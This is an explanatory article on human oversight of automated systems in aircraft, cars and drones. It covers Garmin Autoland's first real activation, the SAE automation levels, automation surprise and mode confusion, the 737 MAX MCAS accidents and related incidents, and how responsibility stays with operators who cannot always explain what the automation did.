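# Human oversight of autonomous systems when pilots, ground operators and drivers cannot explain an automated action

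## What it means to supervise a machine that acts on its own

Human oversight of an autonomous system means that a person watches a machine fly, steer or navigate, can step in, and answers for the result. This person, called the operator, may be a pilot in the cockpit, a driver at the wheel, or a ground operator who supervises vehicles from somewhere else, such as a drone crew member, an air traffic controller or a remote assistant for driverless cars. An automated action is anything the system does without a direct command from the operator at that moment, including failing to act. Operators often cannot say why an automated action happened, sometimes not even afterward, but they may still have to answer for it.

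On December 20, 2025, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland, an emergency system from the avionics maker Garmin, came on automatically. It can choose an airport, fly there, land and brake to a stop with nobody touching the controls. Thurber reports in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* that the system picked Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and that on the way a synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. Both pilots were conscious but left the system on, and it landed the aircraft safely.

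Garmin called this the first start-to-finish use of Autoland in a real emergency. Daleo (2026) reported in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that it was still the only recorded one in October 2026, when more than 2,500 aircraft carried the system. One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability. The case is more useful for separating three questions that are usually mixed together: what the machine did, who could have stopped it, and who is accountable for it.

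### The landing near Denver

The machine's actions are fairly easy to establish because most of them were preprogrammed. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) sets out the sequence. When the cabin loses pressure, an emergency descent mode by default turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and takes it down to 15,000 feet. If nobody has canceled the mode by then, Autoland activates. It sets the emergency transponder code, ranks the airports within reach, flies to the one it has selected and broadcasts what it will do.

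The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Autoland Overview* adds that, after the descent, the system checks whether the pilot responds and starts Autoland if there is no input. *Hands off*, from the US aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, describes a similar test for a pilot who has stopped touching the controls. The displays show "Are you alert?", and if nobody presses a button, the system treats the pilot as incapacitated. The alarming phrase on the radio was fixed text from the message template, not a diagnosis, and the Civil Aviation Authority's list of messages has no version for a crew that is awake.

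The pilots could have cancelled Autoland at any time by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the yoke, but they could not keep some of its functions and turn off the rest. Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the flight, gave that "binary (all-or-nothing) function" as one reason the crew left the system engaged, along with cloud, mountains, active icing and a pressure loss they could not explain. The crew chose to monitor Autoland and step in only if it went wrong. The alternative, as AVBrief's *So Who’s Really in Charge Here?* describes it, was to interrupt Autoland to get back on the normal frequency and work the problem themselves.

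The tower controller had much less power. Franklin (2021) explains in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that Autoland cannot act on a controller's instructions. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, it also does not account for other aircraft, respond to collision-avoidance commands or abandon a landing when the runway is blocked. The controller at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan told other traffic that a King Air without a radio was coming in, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to everyone else. This contributed to safety because Autoland could not keep other aircraft out of the way.

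Sources disagree about whether the crew used the system properly. Franklin says nobody should use it when the pilot is fully capable of landing. The Air Current, an aviation news service, observed that leaving it on was not exactly what Garmin and the FAA had in mind at certification. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* is more permissive and describes Autoland as a tool for other emergencies as well. The answer depends largely on what "fully capable" means for two people in oxygen masks, in icing cloud over mountains, with a fault they don't understand. The FAA told Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*, that it was investigating. Regardless of whether the crew decided correctly, US law had already settled who was responsible for the flight, and it did not assign that responsibility to Garmin's software.

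### When a driver stops being a driver

The same questions apply to cars, which far more people operate, most of them without professional training. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering society's standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. EASA has separate levels for AI in aviation. The SAE standard divides driving into steering and speed control, watching the road and responding to it, and the fallback, which means taking over when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for.

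| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person, when the need arises | Fallback-ready user |
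| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Passenger |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Passenger |

Levels 1 to 4 work only in specified conditions, such as certain highways in fair weather. Level 5 works in any conditions a human driver could manage.

The important distinction is between Level 2 and the levels above it. In a Level 2 car, the driver still has to notice the stopped truck or the child at the curb without waiting for a warning. This is true even though the car can hold its lane and keep its distance for an hour without help, and may look to a passenger like a car that drives itself. SAE uses the word "supervise" for the driver's role, which covers monitoring the feature, correcting it when it acts wrongly and doing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone.

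At Level 3, the person no longer has to watch the road but must be what SAE calls "receptive", meaning able to notice a request to take over, or an obvious failure such as a burst tire, and then act on it. SAE compares this to hearing a fire alarm without having been listening for it. At Level 4, the person doesn't have even that duty. Someone in the driver's seat is a passenger while the feature is engaged, and the car must bring itself to a safe state if it runs into trouble. The person also gives up some immediate control, since a Level 4 system may delay disengaging when the user asks, whereas Level 2 and 3 systems disengage immediately.

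Two features of the scheme matter when something goes wrong. First, a level describes the role the manufacturer designed for the person, which may differ from what the person is doing. According to SAE, a driver who stops monitoring still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". The manufacturer assigns the level, and nobody can work it out just by observing the car. Second, levels belong to features, not vehicles. One car may have a Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 system for traffic jams, so the same person can go from driver to fallback-ready user and back in a single commute, and has to know at each moment which role applies. SAE adds that the levels are "technical rather than legal". A court can use them to establish what the manufacturer expected of the driver, but they don't settle who should pay.

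The standard makes a similar distinction for people outside the vehicle: a remote driver steers and brakes in real time, while a remote assistant only advises. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, but the car still does all the driving. If the bag had contained something solid, the assistant would have wrongly approved a maneuver that the car carried out.

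Autoland fits this scale badly. It resembles Level 4 because it flies the aircraft and handles its own fallback, but it cannot detect other traffic, a limitation that no Level 4 car could be allowed. Under SAE's scheme, the person in the front seat of a Level 4 vehicle also becomes a passenger, whereas the King Air's captain did not.

### Explanations during and after

An explanation in operation is information given to the operator, before or during an automated action, about what the system is doing and why. It is meant to help the operator decide whether to step in. It has to arrive in time and be short enough to absorb under pressure, and it can leave out nearly everything about the system's inner workings.

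An explanation after the event is an account of causes that investigators or courts reconstruct from records. Its purpose is to prevent a repeat and settle who was at fault. It can take months and run to hundreds of pages, and it comes too late to help the people on board.

Autoland does give explanations while it operates, but they are mostly for passengers. Franklin writes that within about 15 seconds of activation, the screens and headsets begin to give information about the route, the landing place and the time. Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence* describes the displays switching at that point from pilots' data to simplified information for passengers, with instructions such as keeping hands and feet away from the controls. This makes sense if the pilot has collapsed, but in the King Air, two trained pilots who meant to monitor the system had a display designed for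 people who can't fly.

The controllers also received an explanation by radio, which was accurate about what the aircraft was doing but wrong about why. Such an error could cause harm, because the Civil Aviation Authority advises controllers to assume a medical emergency on board whenever Autoland is active. One of the pilots did get through on the emergency frequency. Another pilot in the area told Thurber that he had heard a man, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of cabin pressure, and that the voice stopped after a couple of calls. The automated messages continued. Sweeney and Ali's story for ABC at first reported an incapacitated pilot, based on the automated audio, and later carried a correction. The correction relied on a statement made soon after the event by Buffalo River Aviation, which had an interest in how its crew looked.

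An older accident shows how much clearer an explanation can be after the event than during it. In 1994 an Airbus A310 of the Russian airline Aeroflot crashed in Siberia after the captain let his children sit at the controls. *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation*, a 2019 article on the UK government's website, reports that one child pushed against the control column for 30 seconds. The flight computer responded by returning the ailerons, which bank the aircraft, to manual control while the autopilot kept everything else. The only notice was a small, silent light, which the pilots, used to audible warnings in Russian aircraft, apparently missed. They fought the controls until the aircraft hit the ground. Investigators later concluded that the crew could have escaped by letting go of the column and re-engaging the autopilot.

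### Authority can move, responsibility stays

Under 14 CFR 91.3, the US rule on the responsibility and authority of the pilot in command, the pilot is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the other flight rules as far as the emergency requires, and must send the FAA a written report of the deviation if the FAA asks for one.

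The rule joins responsibility to authority, which was fair for most of aviation's history. Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, argues that automation has made it unfair. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), she pointed out that a pilot can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". This applies to all pilots, including remote ones, however much of the flying the automation does. The machine acts as its designers built it to, while the pilot has to detect subtle problems in time and take over at once, often in a situation he or she has rarely practiced.

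Her case depends as much on the claim that humans are poor monitors of things that seldom fail as it does on the law. She traces that finding to a 1951 National Research Council report. If people were good at such monitoring, holding them responsible without giving them moment-to-moment control would be demanding but fair. She adds that most autonomous systems cannot detect when they reach their limits and alert the supervisor, who therefore has to wait for trouble. She still does not advocate removing the pilot. By her figures, something technical malfunctions on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually deal with it quietly.

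Commanders have always answered for things they did not do themselves. A captain is responsible for a landing that the copilot flies, but the copilot can tell the captain what is happening and why. Pritchett gives the example of one pilot telling the other that he will slow down if they meet turbulence, and explaining the reason. She wants automation to announce what it is doing and why in the same way, and to ask for help before it reaches its limits. On this view, the captain's responsibility for the copilot is tolerable because the captain can follow what the copilot intends, which is not possible with a machine that does not explain its actions.

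*The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation* suggests that automation may have advanced so far that pilots can no longer take full responsibility for every aspect of flight safety. Published after the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, the article cites them as proof that pilots cannot always override the system. This is a stronger complaint than Pritchett's, because a pilot who cannot override the system has lost authority as well. The article also reports that some pilots wanted to switch off part of their automation but could only switch off all of it or none. The King Air's crew faced the same choice six years later.

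Buffalo River Aviation defended its crew by citing rule 91.3, arguing that the pilots had used their emergency authority under it to leave the machine in control. That is a reasonable reading of the rule, and it supports Pritchett's point that the crew could hand over the flying but would still have been responsible for a crash.

### The accountability gap

An accountability gap opens when a person must answer for an automated action but has lost any one of knowledge of the action, control over it, or a record of it. A driver who sees the car drifting toward a barrier but cannot override the steering has lost control. A pilot who doesn't know that the autopilot has stopped controlling the ailerons has no reason to press the disconnect button, even though it works. Either may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

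The record of what the machine did is easier to overlook, because people need it only afterward. Suppose a driver understood what the car was doing and braked in time, but the brakes did not respond. Without data from the car, that driver has no more evidence of braking than one who never braked.

Measured this way, the King Air's crew did fairly well. They had a crude but working button. They knew where the aircraft was going and when it would land, though the company's only explanation of why it went there is "per Garmin criteria". The record is the weakest of the three. The public can listen to the tower recording and look up the flight track, and Autoland is built to notify Garmin by satellite when it activates. None of that shows whether the pilots chose to leave Autoland on, because a crew that froze would have produced the same track and broadcasts. The public evidence that these two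 pilots made a choice is a statement from their employer.

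## Why pilots are surprised by what their aircraft does

The King Air's crew knew that Autoland was flying and where it was taking them. Airline pilots sometimes know less than that about an ordinary autopilot. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something the operator did not expect, and the pilot asks, "What is it doing now?" Usually the autopilot is working as designed, and the pilot's mental model, or working idea of how the system behaves, is wrong or incomplete.

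### How a surprise builds up

Many surprises begin with a change of mode. A mode is a setting that determines what the autopilot maintains, such as an altitude or a rate of descent, and which controls it uses. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, a survey study, describes several ways a mode can change. A pilot may press a button, or may arm a mode that takes over later, when the aircraft crosses a radio beam. The system also makes some changes on its own, for example when the aircraft flies too fast. Pilots can easily miss these automatic changes because they did nothing to trigger them.

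The display does show the new mode, but not prominently. The flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of the main flight display, shows modes as codes a few letters long, and a new code simply replaces the old one. Research cited in the Brazilian study found that pilots spent less than 5% of their viewing time on this strip. They mostly confirm a mode from the aircraft's pitch, thrust and speed instead, which works as long as different modes produce visibly different flight.

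Sometimes two modes look alike for a while, and the pilot believes the aircraft is in one when it is in the other. This is called mode confusion. The pilot has no sign of the mistake until the aircraft levels off, speeds up or fails to stop descending. The pilot then has to work out whether the cause is a fault, a mistaken input or normal behavior he or she has never seen, while the crew still has to fly the aircraft and answer the radio.

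### One button, six kinds of descent

Pilots report more of this confusion with vertical navigation, or VNAV, than with any other autopilot function. The crew enters a route with its altitude and speed limits, the flight management computer calculates a descent path, and the autopilot follows it. *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (Sherry, Feary and colleagues, 2001), a NASA analysis, found that pressing the single VNAV button during a descent could start any of six behaviors, depending largely on where the aircraft was relative to the calculated path.

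VNAV could also switch behaviors by itself. If the aircraft exceeded its planned speed by some threshold, typically 20 knots, the function stopped following the path and held a speed instead. Cockpit displays generally did not show the threshold.

The annunciator also lacked a separate code for each of the six behaviors. In the version that Sherry and colleagues studied, which they considered representative of Boeing and Airbus designs, the same code could mean that the aircraft had started down late and was returning to the path from above, or that it had started early and was converging from below. To know which, a pilot had to combine the code with the aircraft's position and a set of memorized rules. Airlines taught only the basic features and in effect left pilots to learn the rest from each other.

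Even a pilot who understands most of this can be surprised. When a controller asks for a faster descent, for example, the pilot may extend the airbrakes. If VNAV is following the path, the aircraft won't descend any faster, because the autopilot holds the path and the extra drag only reduces speed or requires more thrust.

Sherry and colleagues wanted each button to have one behavior and each behavior to have its own display. They proposed a separate button for capturing the descent path or, failing that, a changing label on the VNAV button to show what pressing it would do. The label would give pilots an explanation before the aircraft acted. The problem has persisted, and the trade publication AIN (2024), reviewing pilots' reports to a NASA safety program, noted that the most common crew errors were the same as in the past.

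### A Thai Airways 777 at Melbourne

On July 24, 2011, a Thai Airways Boeing 777 from Bangkok was descending toward runway 34 at Melbourne. The crew was using a radio beacon that gives direction but no vertical guidance, so they relied on the aircraft's vertical navigation mode (VNAV) for the descent. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed the flight second by second in *Operational non-compliance involving Boeing 777-3D7, HS-TKD* (2013).

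| Local time | Event | Mode | Altitude (ft) | Lowest altitude allowed (ft) | Altitude set by crew (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:15:47 | Autopilot changes mode and raises the nose | VNAV path | 3,300 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 20:16:05 | Crew selects flight level change | Flight level change | 3,250 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 20:16:46 | Aircraft levels off, after crew resets the target | Altitude hold | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
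| 20:17:04 | Crew sets a new target and descends | Flight level change | 2,900 | 1,950 | 970 |
| 20:18:48 | Crew disconnects the autopilot | Flight level change | 1,300 | 1,950 | 970 |
| 20:19:00 | Tower orders a go-around | Altitude hold | 1,000 | 1,950 | 970 |
| 20:19:47 | Crew begins the go-around | Go-around | 1,200 | 920 | 4,000 |

VNAV held a speed of 230 knots until 20:15:47. Then, as the aircraft neared the 3,000-foot limit for that part of the approach, VNAV switched by design to following the calculated path. The aircraft was about 140 feet below the path, which was at 3,440 feet at that point, so the autopilot raised the nose to fly level until the aircraft met the descending path.

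The captain had never seen this happen. The ATSB thought the aircraft might already have been on or above the path on earlier approaches, where the same mode change would hardly have moved the nose. The captain suspected a fault, was unsure whether VNAV would work if he selected it again, and told the first officer to use flight level change instead. In that mode the autopilot adjusts the pitch to hold a speed and descends to whatever altitude the crew has set, regardless of the altitude limits along the approach.

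About a minute later, the crew set 970 feet, their minimum for the end of the approach, although they had to stay above 1,950 feet for several more miles. With the engines at idle, the aircraft sank to 984 feet 12 kilometers from the runway, where it should have been at about 2,400 feet. The tower controller noticed and ordered the crew to abandon the approach. They stopped the descent but took about 50 seconds to begin the go-around. On the second approach, the captain flew the aircraft himself and used VNAV, the function he had thought was broken.

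A short message such as "below path, leveling off until path reached" would have answered the captain's question as soon as it arose. It would not have corrected the 970-foot setting, which was a separate mistake. But if he had kept VNAV on, the approach limits stored in the computer would still have applied, and that mistake would probably have mattered much less. Wang's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* lists whether a system should disclose its reason for a change as an open design question. After the incident, Thai Airways adopted a partial substitute by requiring crews to say in the approach briefing what they expected the autopilot to do.

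### How often it happens

The Melbourne incident came to light because a controller saw a low aircraft. Most surprises leave no such trace, so researchers have asked pilots about them. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* (2017) and estimated that each pilot had about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. Pilots reported more surprises if they had less experience, used more complex modes or worked shifts of over eight hours.

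The typical pilot in that sample made 28 flights a month, which works out to roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Surprise is therefore a normal part of the job, and serious results are rare enough that pilots could stop taking it seriously. The figures come from volunteers' memories, and the volunteers may have had more surprises to report than the pilots who didn't answer.

The Brazilian survey of 145 pilots in June 2021 found a similar rate for mode confusion alone, about two cases per pilot in the previous year, although a third of the pilots reported none. Three VNAV submodes ranked as the most confusing modes. The ranking is tentative because 81% of the respondents flew the Boeing 737, and the questionnaire listed all of that aircraft's modes but only some of Airbus's. It does fit older American evidence. Sherry and colleagues cite a review of pilots' anonymous reports in which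 63% of pilots' problems with cockpit automation concerned the combined control of vertical path and speed.

Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* credits Joris Field of the "National Aerospace Library" with a survey of 145 pilots that found two mode confusions a year, with VNAV the worst source. The sample size and both findings match the Brazilian survey, which is almost certainly the original. Field coauthored one of the models of surprise that de Boer and Dekker later tested, which may explain the attribution. *Automation Surprise* also calls approach and landing the most dangerous phase, but the Brazilian researchers asked where confusion was most likely, not where it was most dangerous. Only 5% of the pilots chose landing, against 36% for approach and 23% for the go-around.

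### Too much trust or too little knowledge

Researchers disagree about why surprises happen, and what airlines and manufacturers should do about them depends on the cause. De Boer and Dekker (2017) used the Dutch survey to compare two accounts in *Models of Automation Surprise*.

Parasuraman and Manzey's model starts with overtrust. A pilot who has seen the automation work many times checks it less, misses signs that something is wrong and loses track of the situation. If this is right, we would expect pilots to often need an alarm or a colleague to alert them to the problem, to blame excessive trust afterward, and to trust the system much less after even one event that contradicts that trust.

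Rankin, Woltjer and Field start with how pilots make sense of the cockpit. People fit what they see into a frame, an existing idea of what is going on, until the mismatch grows too large and they have to find a new one. On this account, pilots will often discover the surprise themselves and blame gaps in their own knowledge. They may also keep trusting the system, because they have learned something about it and have not necessarily seen it fail.

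The answers fit the second model better. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust had not changed at all, and only 9% reported a drop above the midpoint of the scale. Among those who said how they had discovered the surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves, a warning system had alerted 7%, and the other pilot had alerted 5%.

The evidence on causes is weaker than it looks. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of the events, and de Boer and Dekker read most of these answers as misunderstandings, because certified aircraft systems rarely fail. The captain at Melbourne fits that reading, but the survey could not check whether the other pilots did. De Boer and Dekker also report that too much trust made up only 12% of answers, but pilots gave that answer for 38 of the 180 events, or about a fifth.

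The questionnaire also asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" That wording favors surprises that pilots noticed themselves. Pilots could not report a wrong mode they never noticed, and the overtrust model is best suited to explain those cases.

If overtrust is the main cause, airlines should train pilots to keep checking and manufacturers should add alerts for when they don't. If poor understanding is the main cause, manufacturers should simplify the modes and make them visible, and training should teach the system's logic and include situations with conflicting clues. De Boer and Dekker prefer the second course. Their data support it for everyday surprises, but almost every flight in their survey ended well, so the survey is weak evidence about the rare surprises that end in a crash.

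*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots first practiced recovering from an aerodynamic stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. They then faced the same stall twice, once knowing it was coming and once after being told to expect a test of spatial illusions. In the surprise test, the researchers triggered the stall while the pilots were looking down to rate their motion sickness. Pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when they were surprised. The distraction probably accounts for some of the difference, but real surprises often come with distractions too.

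### MCAS and the two Lion Air flights

In the Melbourne incident, the Thai captain misunderstood a function that he had chosen and that was named on his display. The pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, by contrast, faced a system that most of them had never heard of and that was acting on false data.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them farther forward. As a result, the nose tended to rise too easily when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the measured angle was too high, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

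Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers. It could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation and dropped the g-force condition. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight, so a high reading from that sensor alone could now trigger it.

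A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control yoke, which also move the stabilizer. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could start again if the sensor still read high. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. MCAS fit poorly with Boeing's traditional philosophy, which Fortune (2018) described as leaving more authority with pilots than Airbus did.

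With the FAA's agreement, Boeing left MCAS, software that could move the 737 MAX's stabilizer automatically, out of the pilots' operating manual. Pilots moving from the older 737 needed only a short computer course. Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need to know what was moving the stabilizer, because they would recognize a "runaway stabilizer" and cut power to the trim motors, a step they had memorized. Its safety analysis assumed that they would react within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

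On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Denpasar in Bali for Jakarta with a newly fitted left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee described the flight in its 2019 final report. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at takeoff and continued for the whole flight. His airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's, so he compared the instruments and gave the first officer control. Once the flaps were up, the aircraft kept trimming itself nose down.

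A third pilot was riding in the cockpit. The captain switched off the trim motors, turned them back on, saw the problem return and switched them off for good. The crew then adjusted the stabilizer with a hand wheel and flew on to Jakarta, without knowing that MCAS existed. The captain recorded the airspeed and altitude warnings and a pressure light in the aircraft's log. He did not mention the stick shaker or the trim switches, so the mechanics and the next crew did not have the most useful information from the flight.

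That crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS began pushing the nose down, and the captain countered it with the trim switches more than 20 times while the first officer searched the handbook for a checklist on unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed over control, without knowing why his use of the switches had worked or that he needed to tell the first officer about it. The first officer pressed the switch too briefly to undo each push, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

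An MCAS activation also looked different from the runaway stabilizer that Boeing expected pilots to recognize. A runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again a few seconds later, while the stick shaker and several other warnings were active. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not bought.

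### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing the symptoms and directing crews to the trim cutout switches. The bulletin did not name MCAS, but a message to airlines a few days later did, which gave pilots a partial explanation in addition to the procedure.

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew reported a "flight control problem" and lost contact shortly afterward. All 157 people on board died. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, soon after takeoff the left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15, and the captain's stick shaker started. After the crew raised the flaps and the autopilot disconnected, MCAS pushed the nose down twice.

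The first officer correctly called for the trim cutout, and the captain agreed. This stopped MCAS, but the stabilizer was already well out of position and the engines were still at takeoff power. As the speed rose past the aircraft's limit, the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. The crew then apparently switched electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after takeoff. Regulators kept the MAX grounded worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24.

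Investigators still disagree about the crew's part in the crash. The final report from Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau is *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022). Its statement of probable cause, as reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, attributes the crash to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, triggered by a false sensor reading. Africanews (2022) reported that the head of the investigation also blamed Boeing for failing to disclose problems with MCAS early.

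France's investigators, the BEA, who had assisted the inquiry, concluded that the crew's inadequate actions and poor cooperation, especially early in the flight, had contributed to the accident, according to AIN (2023). The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but objected to calling the aircraft unrecoverable, because it believed a crew that followed the existing procedures could have saved it. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* states that design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the accident, but that some people involved in the inquiry thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater role.

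In a passage quoted in Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators*, the Ethiopian bureau argues that procedures assume a crew can diagnose a fault quickly, whereas a very unusual situation "can lead to a total loss of understanding". The bureau calls the stick shaker a major disruption. This explanation is plausible, and the simulator experiment with stalls supports it. It is also a reason to examine the crew's actions closely, which the bureau did not do in its report. John Lauber, a former member of the US board, told AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that many issues deserved fuller study to explain why the crew had failed to act effectively.

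The two positions are more compatible than they seem. A crew that had reduced power early and trimmed the nose back up before using the cutout switches would probably have survived. But Boeing's design made survival depend on the crew doing this within minutes, while a false stall warning gave them reason to keep the power on.

A message explaining why MCAS had activated would have been false, because MCAS read only the left angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty. It could have displayed "nose down, angle of attack too high", and the stick shaker, driven by the same sensor, would have seemed to confirm it. A useful message, such as "left angle-of-attack sensor unreliable, ignore stall warning", would have required comparing the two sensors. A computer that can make that comparison can also keep MCAS off instead of leaving the pilot to deal with the problem. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares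 both sensors and stays off when they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It also activates only once each time the angle rises, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

### Recovering without a diagnosis

Comparing sensors does not always work either. On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched down. It lost 650 feet, and less than three minutes later it pitched down again and lost 400. The drops threw people and loose objects against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

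The A330's flight computers compared angle-of-attack data from three units. Australian investigators found in their 2011 final report that one unit had begun sending brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes. When a spike arrived, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike arrived just as that period ended, the computers could treat it as valid. They then lowered the nose to protect the aircraft from a stall that wasn't happening.

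The captain pulled back on his sidestick. The aircraft did not respond at first, but each false command lasted less than two seconds, and then he regained control. The crew faced a stream of fault messages and contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. They could not identify the cause or rule out a third dive, so they diverted and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia. The investigators found the flaw in the computers' logic, but when they closed the case after three years, they still did not know why the unit had sent the spikes.

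A single reliable message identifying the faulty unit and whether the dive could happen again would have helped this crew, but more messages would not have. The computers could not have provided it, because they had just failed to detect that the data was false. The crew managed without a diagnosis because they had enough altitude and the nose-down commands stopped by themselves. In contrast, the MAX crews were close to the ground, and MCAS kept reactivating.

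In a milder case on October 30, 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down in cruise without a command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to the hospital. In an emergency directive the following month, EASA described a brief and limited loss of altitude, with the autopilot engaged throughout. The crew therefore had little to correct by hand. Afterward, they mainly had to decide whether the aircraft was safe to keep flying and where to take the injured.

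EASA said a malfunction in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons may have contributed. On November 28 Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in those computers, and that about 6,000 aircraft of the A320 family might need a change. EASA ordered airlines to make the change before the next normal flight. On most aircraft, technicians reinstalled an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours, while some older aircraft needed new hardware.

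No explanation could have reached the JetBlue pilots in time to prevent the drop. A message afterward that a flight control computer had produced a bad command would have helped them judge the risk of continuing to Newark. But a computer with corrupted data may not detect the error, so another computer would have to check its output and send the message.

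## When the operator is on the ground

The JetBlue pilots at least felt their aircraft drop. A ground operator feels no motion or vibration and hears no engine noise unless the system is built to transmit them. Otherwise the operator has only the camera views and the display. An engine failure that would be obvious in a cockpit may appear on the ground as one number going down.

The operator also sees the scene slightly late because data takes time to arrive, and each command takes time to travel back. If the round trip lasts half a second, a car at 30 mph travels 22 feet in that time, plus the distance it covers while the operator is thinking.

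Sometimes the link between a drone and its ground station fails completely. On July 10, 2011, a Predator, an armed surveillance drone, stopped sending data. Attempts to restore the link failed, and the U.S. Air Force could only presume that the aircraft had crashed. Air Combat Command described a similar loss, in which the wreckage was found a day later, downwind of the last reported position.

Designers program the vehicle to act on its own if it loses its link to the operator. A drone may fly a preset route, and a driverless car may pull over. The operator has to know in advance what the automation will do, because they can't watch it while the link is down.

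### A Predator near Nogales

One drone pilot cut the link to the aircraft on purpose. At about 3:50 a.m. on April 25, 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B crashed about 10 nautical miles northwest of the airport at Nogales, Arizona. It came down within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007). The pilot was at a control station on an army airfield in Sierra Vista.

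The station had two almost identical consoles. According to FlightGlobal, both had a full set of aircraft controls, but the pilot normally flew from the first while a second person worked the camera from the other. On whichever console was flying the aircraft, the condition lever opened or closed the engine's fuel valve. On the camera operator's console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris, and its usual position there would cut off the fuel if that console were flying the aircraft.

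That night the first console locked up, and the pilot moved control to the second. The checklist required him to set the second console's levers to match the first's before switching. He later told investigators that he was in a hurry and had not done it. One of the second console's levers was at fuel cutoff, so the engine lost its fuel when that console took over.

According to the accident report, quoted by AeroSafety World (2007), the pilot saw that the aircraft "was not maintaining altitude, but he did not know why". He did not immediately notice the lever. In a cockpit, he would have noticed the silence and suspected the engine, but he was on the ground and a console had just frozen, so a control problem was a natural guess.

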